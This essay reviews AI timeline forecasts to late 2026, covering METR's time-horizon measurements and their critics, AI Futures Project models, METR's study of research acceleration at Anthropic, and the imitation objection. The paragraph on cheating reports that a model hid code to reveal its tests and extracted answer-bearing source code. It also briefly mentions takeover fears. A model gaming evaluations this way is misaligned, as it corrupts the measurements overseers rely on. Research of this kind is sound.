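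In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR's human testers were a small and biased sample. Their unfamiliarity with each project affects the results. When Kwa and colleagues tested people on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The AI agents' performance matched the contractors' times. If the same ratios apply elsewhere, a two-hour horizon covers work that someone who knows the code would finish in 7 to 24 minutes.

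### The 50% bar and cheating

Marcus also argues that 50% success is too low a bar, because unreliability is the main weakness of these systems. METR accepts that some work is not worth automating until the success rate reaches 98% or more. It cannot yet measure horizons at that level, since a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks of each length. But in the original study the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207, so requiring more reliability delayed the date at which AI reached a given task length but did not slow the trend.

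A 50% success rate is also a higher bar than it sounds. METR's professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 timed attempts at the longer tasks, or 51%, although METR says that they often failed for reasons unrelated to difficulty. The 50% is also an average across tasks. On tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. An employer who learned which tasks were in each group could use the model more reliably than the average suggests.

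Cheating is harder to correct for. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes hid code in its submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and on one task it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. Counting these attempts as failures gives the 11.3 hours in the table. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is over four and a half doublings above the lowest, or about 18 months of progress at the faster rate. METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

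### Tasks that a program can score

Every task in the suite is scored automatically, which makes the measurements possible but leaves out much of ordinary work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. A model's horizon may therefore grow faster than its ability to do other work. Work can also pass an automatic test without being good enough. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in a well-known benchmark, for poor quality or for breaking the project's conventions.

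To measure how messiness affects performance, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and tidy ones. If this holds beyond these tasks, AI's progress on messy work is only some number of doublings in task length behind its progress on tidy work. But even the messier tasks had automatic scores, so the comparison doesn't cover work that only a person can judge.

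### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) that forecasters no longer need to guess how benchmark results carry over to real work. In September, OpenAI published monthly figures for how often AI succeeded at its researchers' tasks, grouped by task length. It extended the series in November and revised its method. Google published a similar chart for a single period when it announced its Gemini 4 Argon model.

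Naam estimates from these data that the 80% horizon, the length of task AI completes with 80% success, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. His OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted it for failures that might have come from ambiguous or impossible requests or from faulty tools. He then estimated what METR's benchmark would predict for the same models, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points on Epoch AI's general capability index. The predicted horizon was 33 times the real one at OpenAI and 41 times the real one at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario forecast a horizon more than 100 times the real one.

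Naam acknowledges that METR expected a gap, since people who know a project work much faster than METR's contractors. He puts the expected difference at up to tenfold and attributes the rest of the gap to the messiness of real work. By METR's own comparison, familiarity could account for a factor of 5 to 18 if the company data use the times of people who know the project, which would leave a factor of roughly 2 to 8 for messiness and everything else.

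Even the full gap, a factor of 33, is only about five doublings, which would take about 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam's case for a late date therefore depends on his other claim, that horizons in real work are growing much more slowly. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far less between June and October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend predicted, so the gap is widening.

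Starting from tasks of 16 minutes in October 2026, AI would need 9.3 doublings to reach tasks that take a month of work, or 167 hours. It would get there in late 2029 if the length doubled every four months, in early 2032 if it doubled every seven months, and in early 2036 if it doubled every year. The one-year rate is invented, but it shows how much more the growth rate matters than the starting point.

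Four months is a short period for estimating that rate. The tasks also weren't a fixed set, because the company data cover whatever staff gave the models. As models improve, people may give them harder tasks of the same length, so the success rate could stay flat even as the models got better. But whether AI can replace workers depends on how well it does real tasks, and Naam's data include the unclear instructions and broken tools that METR removes. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before. That doesn't contradict him, because the report concerned well-defined tasks, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains.

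### METR's tests of open-ended work

METR has also begun to measure less tidy work. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes its "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public project to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two, and METR estimated that each further 1% reduction cost about $2,500 in human labour. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved the largest improvement, 1.5%.

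These gains are small, but the project was already highly optimised. At METR's assumed wage of $150 an hour, $3,300 would pay for 22 hours of human work. That is not obviously worse than what the same generation of models achieved on tidy software tasks, although the budget also has to cover compute, and the cost of human work is very uncertain.

The November update included tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

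The result on philosophy fits poorly with a simple version of the imitation objection, because people have written a great deal about which philosophical arguments are good, and a system that only imitated human writing should have plenty to copy. But no program can check the answer. This suggests that the difficulty of rewarding good judgment in training partly holds current models back, and a forecast for such work has to estimate how soon developers will overcome it.

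## Forecasts in which AI speeds up its own development

Forecasters who extend METR's trend to a working month assume that time horizons will keep doubling at about their recent rate. Those with the shortest published timelines expect the doubling to speed up, because AI is taking over part of the work of building its successors. A better model speeds up the research, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the research further. The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed forecasts of this kind. It released the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has revised its forecast dates several times since.

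### From coding to research to superintelligence

The group's AI Futures Model of December 2025 simulates research at a leading AI company in three stages. In the first, AI automates coding. The model extrapolates METR's time horizons to the length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs, and calculates how much effective compute that will take. Faster coding lets the company set up experiments sooner, and the experiments improve its algorithms, which raises effective compute.

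The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. AI still lacks research taste at this point. With better taste, a company learns more from each experiment, so it can progress faster with the same chips. The length of the stage depends on how good AI's taste is when coding becomes automatic, how quickly that taste improves, and how much a shortage of computing power for experiments slows the company.

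In the third stage people no longer contribute to the research. AI keeps getting better at it, but the remaining improvements also get harder to find. In a simplified version, let *A* be the efficiency of the algorithms. Suppose that AI's research output rises as *A*^*σ* and the effort needed for each further percentage gain rises as *A*^*β*. Then

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*^(*σ* − *β*)

If *σ* is larger than *β*, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, even without new chips. Forecasters call this a software-only singularity. If *β* is larger, progress slows until the company gets more computing power. The full model allows for both outcomes.

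These forecasts use METR's measurements of time horizons and data on the past growth of computing power. The forecasters rely on their own judgment for the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, how fast research taste improves and how fast ideas get harder to find. These judgments can change quickly. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo cut the horizon he required, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If time horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the forecast date for an Automated Coder forward by about six months.

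The forecasters also adjust the model's results by hand. In January 2026, Eli Lifland predicted that the Automated Coder would arrive about a year and a half later than in the model's forecast. He predicted that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive about a year and a half earlier than in the model's forecast, because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip research and the wider economy.

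### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wanted to rely less on time horizons, because nobody knows which length to use as the target or how much the doublings will speed up. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) added two alternatives, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the companies' software engineers. They prefer the one based on coding uplift.

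The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. The authors subtract 1 because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. The wait is then

doubling time × log₂((uplift of an Automated Coder − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder:

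5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, this gives May 2028. Using the full model's median requirement, an uplift of 32, would delay the date by less than four months. The authors lowered the requirement because the model leaves out the possibility that AI completes coding tasks less efficiently than people do.

The present uplift matters more, and the evidence for its size is poor. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2. METR considers this too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole, which also includes tasks that AI probably helps with less than coding. The next table changes this estimate and keeps Kokotajlo's other two.

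| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | Upper end of METR's study | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic's staff survey | September 2027 |

The doubling time is also based largely on reports from Anthropic's staff. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The authors lengthened this to three and a half months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt, who think the doubling is slower.

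Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If they overstate uplift minus 1 by the same factor in every survey, the estimated uplift is too high but the doubling time is unaffected. If the overstatement grew between surveys, the doubling time would look too short. This may have happened, since enthusiasm for coding agents rose sharply in late 2025. The paper calls it somewhat encouraging that time horizons, revenue and uplift give similar dates for the Automated Coder, but all three partly measure the same thing: how useful recent models are for writing software.

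### How the authors' dates have moved

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI, meaning TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI, meaning TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Before the April 2026 update | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
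| Before the November 2026 update | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

When *AI 2027* came out, two versions of its forecasting model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, a forerunner of the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was 2030, because he gave some weight to the possibility that the model was flawed or incomplete. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved their AGI dates later. Lifland moved his to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down, and to 2035 in November, after early results from the new forecasting model. Kokotajlo moved his to about 2030 because events were moving more slowly than in the scenario.

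Press reports in early 2026 misreported this as a delay from 2027 to 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* identifies two mistakes in the coverage. Journalists had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median or similar figure from the new one. They had also attributed the default forecast on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although it used Lifland's inputs. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years later, to the end of 2030.

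The dates started to move earlier again in April. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the change mainly to METR's new measurements, which led the group to shorten its estimated doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. The group also gave a little weight to company researchers' repeated claims that automated AI research was close. It reasoned that if nobody at the companies had expected to automate coding by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it would happen by then.

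In August the medians moved about seven months earlier for Kokotajlo and half a year earlier for Lifland. Their 10th percentiles for the Automated Coder were only five months apart, in January and June 2027, but their 90th percentiles were April 2030 and October 2070. They therefore disagreed much less about whether coding could be automated soon than about how long it might take if something went wrong. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029.

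### How well *AI 2027* has done

*AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI agents are unreliable in 2025, coding is fully automated in early 2027 and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress during 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

The individual predictions in AI 2027 varied a lot in accuracy. It predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's yearly revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule, including that companies would sell agents as personal assistants but few people would use them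 much.

The 65% comes from averaging within categories first, the method the forecasters prefer. If each prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. The choice of reference line can matter too. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the April 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events of 2027 take longer to arrive. January 2027 was 21 months after publication, and

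21 / 0.65 ≈ 32 months

which moves the start of the takeoff, the passage from automated coding to superintelligence, to late 2027. Its end moves to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected the growth of computing power and staff to slow down, so they adjusted these dates to mid-2028 and mid-2030. They later raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%.

In February they also judged that AI was speeding up research less than the scenario had predicted, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of how much AI helped in early 2025. By November they thought the speedup was five months ahead of the scenario, though almost all the evidence for this change came from one company. AI's contribution to research can run ahead of *AI 2027* even while test scores lag behind it, and that contribution matters more than the scores for the years that follow.

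### METR's study of Anthropic

METR staff examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people. The team conducted about fifteen interviews and saw data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

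METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most of the staff on the project accepted the estimate but still disagreed about parts of the evidence. They had not expected much acceleration, because AI research faces diminishing returns and depends heavily on growing compute.

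The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate depends partly on three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. Anthropic's earlier estimate, made without the newest data, was 1.7 times.

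METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these could not explain why it lasted. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The timing is also consistent with AI being a cause, because the rise began around the time Anthropic's Claude models became able to write code for hours without help. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

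Staff gave much higher figures in informal polls. They said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, roughly double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats the polls as very weak evidence. In its May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR had already criticised the company's survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

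Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a literal fourfold gain very unlikely. Such a gain would mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. A programmer who finishes one task in a quarter of the time may still spend most of the week on things that AI barely speeds up.

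METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal.

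### Anthropic's threshold and Cotra's conclusion

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In August the company reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR analysed the company's private numbers and got a factor of 1.97, according to Rodriguez. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

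Ajeya Cotra, who made the biological-anchors forecast, now works at METR. After reading her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, she concluded that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Her statement, quoted by thezvi, is about the current pace of research and doesn't include a date for human-level AI.

Anthropic announced on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on the overall pace of progress and on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The announcement therefore adds the company's own expectations to METR's findings, but no new measurement that outsiders can check.

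### From METR's estimate to 2027

Lifland and colleagues translate METR's findings into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI. This is close to what one gets by attributing 80% of the measured increase to AI:

1 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 1.72

They stress that speeding up *overall* progress 1.7-fold takes much more than making employees 1.7 times as productive. Suppose, with an invented split, that half of a project's time goes on work AI can speed up and half on waiting for experiments to run. If AI makes the first half *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

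1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / *s*)

An overall speed-up of 1.7 then requires *s* to be about 5.7.

The authors extrapolated from there in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each capability-index point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
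| Extend staff reports of their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-only singularity | During 2027 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods do not account for research speeding up further as AI automates more of it, so the authors consider them cautious in that respect. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if a software-only singularity happens.

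The last method draws many combinations of input values from the forecasters' ranges, simulates the future for each, and discards the runs that do not match the observed speed-up. The median date in the remaining runs is February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 makes the median later, because it removes many of the runs with very fast growth.

In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. If the surprise arose because the inputs had unusual values, keeping only the runs that match the speed-up is the right response. But if the model is wrong in some other way, those runs may be a poor guide to what comes next. The forecasters looked for the cause but could not reach a firm conclusion.

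The agreement among the methods is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nearly all of them rely on recent data from Anthropic, and a mistake in those data would affect most of the dates at once. But the forecasters had good reason to move their dates earlier. If their August forecasts were sensible, they should have revised them a good deal after observing something they had thought very unlikely.

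All of these dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The August forecasts made a stronger assumption, that companies would go as fast as is technically feasible. This assumption matters more now, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in September and several other companies supported him. The forecasters themselves want a pause across the industry, followed by an international agreement.

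Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reached an even more urgent conclusion in three days of talks in November. According to thezvi, he expects very rapid progress soon, thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. An AI takeover is a different event from the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher, and thezvi's summary includes no probability for it.

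Other forecasters also revised their views. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year and now considers superintelligence within one to two years much more likely than before. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance within a year. The blogger thezvi also moved his forecast slightly earlier, but criticised people who revised theirs heavily, since the companies had been describing this pace for months. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a Superhuman AI Researcher existed by the end of 2028.

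### Whether progress really doubled

The philosopher Toby Ord reads the test scores differently. Anthropic trained Mythos in a much larger run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Adjusted for that jump, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before, according to Rodriguez.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and got an intermediate result. A jump at Mythos fits the data quite well if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast as before it. A jump on its own does not fit. Someone looking only at the released models can still argue for one, as thezvi notes, so the case for continuing acceleration depends heavily on the three models that outsiders cannot test.

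METR's own checks allow for a smaller effect. Its alternative analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, mostly near 2. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, which would make its earlier growth an unusually low baseline. Or its models may be less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' are.

Shlegeris replies to Ord that METR based its conclusion mainly on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and that the scores are the part left unredacted. METR confirms that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Outsiders can reasonably give this some weight, because METR had expected less acceleration and took no payment. The economist Karthik Tadepalli also examined public data, expecting to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced. Still, nobody outside the two organisations can check the 80% share attributed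 to AI, and the forecasts depend on that figure as much as on the doubling.

Progress can also accelerate without AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fitting. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A new training method can therefore make a trend steeper, but developers cannot count on finding one every year.

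If the speed-up were 1.4 instead of 1.9, and AI again accounted for 80% of the increase, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3. That is near the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for this year, so it would hardly justify a large revision.

### Compute, experiments and harder ideas

In *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, O'Shei (2026) accepts that AI helps Anthropic's engineers but doubts that the effect will keep growing. AI can write and debug the code for an experiment in hours, but the experiment still needs chips, electricity and clean data, so faster engineers would mainly leave more experiments waiting for machines.

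The invented half-and-half project shows how strong this objection could be. If staff really do their half of the work 12 times as fast, the project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 12) ≈ 1.8

and even infinitely fast staff could not push it past 2. On these numbers, Anthropic's twofold progress would be close to the ceiling, and extrapolating from it would be a serious mistake. If experiments take up only a tenth of the time, the ceiling is 10.

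METR looked for limits of this kind in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and found no evidence of any that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months. It is not confident in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. The finding also doesn't rule out limits that would let progress continue but stop the speed-up from growing.

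Faster coding can't remove the wait for chips, but better research taste can make each experiment more informative. An AI that chose experiments twice as well could learn as much from half as many. This is why the AI Futures Model treats taste separately, and why O'Shei's objection applies more strongly to the Automated Coder than to the Superhuman AI Researcher. An August update to the model added a delay that better taste does not remove, because a company has to train a new AI system before it benefits from many improvements in algorithms. Including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely in the simulations.

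Diminishing returns could also stop the acceleration. In the equation for the third stage, research keeps accelerating only if *σ* exceeds *β*. Suppose that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms raises AI's research output by 40% and makes the next gain 30% harder. Research then proceeds about 8% faster than before (1.4 / 1.3). If output rises by only 20%, research proceeds about 8% slower. METR saw no strong diminishing returns, but a year of rapid progress is not enough to determine whether *σ* will exceed *β* in later research.

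### Well-specified tests and research taste

METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks whose results are easy to grade. METR acknowledges that this could make progress look faster than it is. The estimate could also make progress look slower than it is, because the index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's effects in the world.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam bases his much shorter real-work horizons on data from OpenAI and Google. He says he does this because Anthropic has not published figures of the same detail and quality. His evidence and METR's therefore mostly concern different companies, and Anthropic might really be moving faster than its rivals. Faster progress on tests might also help real research less than METR's result suggests.

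Research taste is hard to test in this way. Lifland and colleagues find that, in the median run that matches the 1.7-fold speed-up, AI already had the taste of a median researcher in September 2026. The direct evidence suggests that AI is less capable than that. Anthropic staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The models also failed to design useful evaluations in METR's November tests.

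Designing evaluations is only one kind of research, and METR saw early signs that autonomous contributions will soon matter more. One Anthropic researcher described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas at once and seeing which work. In that example, AI made it easier to test ideas that people supplied. A Superhuman AI Researcher would also have to choose which ideas were worth testing, and perhaps come up with concepts that no person had written down.

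## The imitation objection, premise by premise

Many critics of the early forecasts doubt that today's methods can produce a system that forms new concepts of its own. Their argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Current systems get their abilities mainly by learning to reproduce the products of human intellectual work.
2. Reproducing those products does not require the ability that people used to make them, and it has not yielded that ability.
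3. Human-level AI needs that ability, above all the ability to form new concepts and to learn from little data.
4. Nothing that developers are now building will soon supply it.

Therefore human-level AI is further off than the performance of current systems suggests.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives premise 1 an 80% chance, and each later premise an 80% chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true is 0.8^4, or about 41%. A person can therefore find every premise likely and still think the argument probably fails. Even if the argument fails, human-level AI could still be far off for another reason, such as a shortage of computing power.

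Premise 1 would be hard to defend if developers could remove most of the human examples from training and still get a model with most of the same ability. Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the obvious place to look for evidence of this.

Premise 2 combines a claim about what is possible with a claim about today's systems. Few people would deny that a machine can reproduce intellectual work without having the ability to create it, since a photocopier does so. The disputed claim is that LLMs still lack that ability after their training. Success on problems unlike anything in the training data would be evidence against that claim, especially if the model could also solve variations of those problems.

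Premise 3 would fail if recombining existing concepts were enough for human-level work, or if huge amounts of data could make up for slow learning. Nobody can test premise 4 until its supporters replace "soon" with a date. The best evidence against it would be a sharp rise in how much models learn from each example, or a model that kept forming new concepts after its release.

### What the critics think is missing

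Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, writing as TsviBT (2023), gives one of the fullest versions of the objection in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*. Benson-Tilsen argues that an LLM's concepts are fixed and partial, and come mostly from its training data. The model can combine them in new ways and draw some new conclusions, but it doesn't rework them to fit a new situation as people do. More training of the same kind adds more partial concepts, each of which takes a lot of data.

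If a person talks sensibly about category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, we can safely infer that they would recognise the same structures in another setting and could work out what follows from dropping one of their properties. TsviBT thinks this inference is unreliable for LLMs, because developers train them for tasks that are short, easy to score and well supplied with examples. People also find these tasks the easiest to check, so the training improves the performances that impress them most. LLMs could be much worse at long work without a clear score. METR's November tests, in which the models designed no useful evaluations, are consistent with this.

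TsviBT later added a comparison with search engines. Someone seeing a search engine for the first time, without knowing that people had written the text on the screen, might think computers had suddenly learned to write like the poet Billy Collins. The comparison is a good warning against inferring ability from output alone. But LLMs, unlike search engines, produce text that nobody has written before, so the dispute is about how far they can depart from existing text.

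TsviBT also doubts that finished work reveals much about the thinking that produced it, and compares learning to think from published writing to working out how a metal-casting machine operates from changes in commodity prices. The prices depend on the machines, so the inference may be possible in theory, but they are a poor source of ideas about how to build one.

Two commenters challenged the claim that AI needs the missing ability. Nick Tarleton suggested that a slow learner might reach the same results with a feasible amount of brute force. TsviBT replied that the need for so much data matters mainly as a symptom. The mechanisms that let people learn from a few examples may also let them create new ideas, and there is little evidence that a system needing vastly more examples has those mechanisms. Raemon argued that clever people mostly combine existing concepts, but do it faster and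 are better at finding useful ones. TsviBT answered that differences between adults are a poor guide, because nearly every child has the important ability and uses it to build an understanding of the world.

Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, compares an LLM's skills to isolated points in the space of possible problems, each with a small area around it. The points are problems whose solutions appear in the training data. A model can therefore do one task and fail at a nearly identical one that a person would find no harder. Ruthenis adds that users often supply part of the intelligence by picking the good ideas out of a model's output and reading sense into the rest.

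Ruthenis also claimed in March 2025 that LLMs were still as bad as GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, at staying on course through long, complex tasks. This claim has become harder to defend, because METR's 50% time horizon has grown from about one hour for the best model of that month to at least 16 hours. Ruthenis attributed earlier gains to more memorised templates and could explain the later gains the same way, but the templates would now have to cover tasks that take a person two working days.

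*My model of what is going on with LLMs* (Wyeth, 2025) rejects the label "stochastic parrot", critics' term for a system that strings words together without regard to meaning. Wyeth pictures the training data as a fine net stretched through the space of possible questions, with almost every question falling near a strand but not on it. On his account, the model answers by generalising from the nearby text, using the methods of thought which that text reflects. He suspects that LLMs still cannot learn efficiently from what is in front of them, keep learning between conversations or plan coherently over long periods.

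Wyeth's main evidence was that LLMs knew more than any human and yet had "never done anything important". A commenter objected that hardly any people make discoveries either. Wyeth replied that a lack of discoveries is more surprising in a system that knows so much, and that LLMs also couldn't manage a project that would take a mediocre employee a week or a month. His second point is weaker now that recent models reportedly complete tasks that would take a person about a working week.

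Wyeth had blamed the missing abilities on next-word prediction, which he thought left a model almost no way to deliberate beyond the next word. Another commenter, hmys, pointed out that the network's internal results at one word also feed into its predictions of much later words, so training rewards it for preparing for those words. Wyeth agreed that this invalidated an important part of his explanation but kept his conclusion. His mistake shows the risk of inferring what a model cannot do from its training task.

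Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs lack a "simple(ish) core of intelligence". His evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, which he regards as a single general learning algorithm made of about 100 million repeating units. The whole brain's design fits into a fairly small genome, yet people with that same design invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes thinks LLM developers make up for the missing core with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. He doesn't expect an LLM ever to found a company and grow it to $1 billion in yearly revenue without human help. The brain shows that a more efficient learning algorithm is possible, but it doesn't show whether a less efficient one can reach the same results.

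Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes them in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026) and says language might not be enough because people seek out information, intervene in the world and care about the consequences, whereas LLMs learn by passively predicting text. LeCun and Browning's claim is narrower than the full objection because it covers only systems trained on language alone, and developers now also train models on the results of the models' own attempts.

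Someone can also agree that LLMs generalise badly without accepting that they only imitate. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying in 2025 that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". But in 2023 Sutskever argued that a network learns about the world, and about people's hopes and motivations, by learning to predict text.

### Decades away or sudden

TsviBT gives the latest date for AGI among these critics. In July 2023, TsviBT estimated a 3–10% chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% in the following 45 years or so, with a median of about 2075. TsviBT defines AGI as a system that affects the world in the way humanity has, by working out how to work things out. TsviBT calls the numbers rough guesses. They are based on TsviBT's belief that AGI needs more ideas as fundamental as search or gradient descent (the method that adjusts a network's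 connections during training), and that researchers can't reach some of these ideas until they have found others.

Carl Shulman, a researcher who expects AI earlier, argues that the yearly chance of AGI is unusually high now because developers are increasing their computing power much faster than before. TsviBT accepts the reasoning only if developers are increasing every input that AGI needs. The number of people doing original work on the nature of intelligence has grown far less than computing power, and many of them work on the same ideas.

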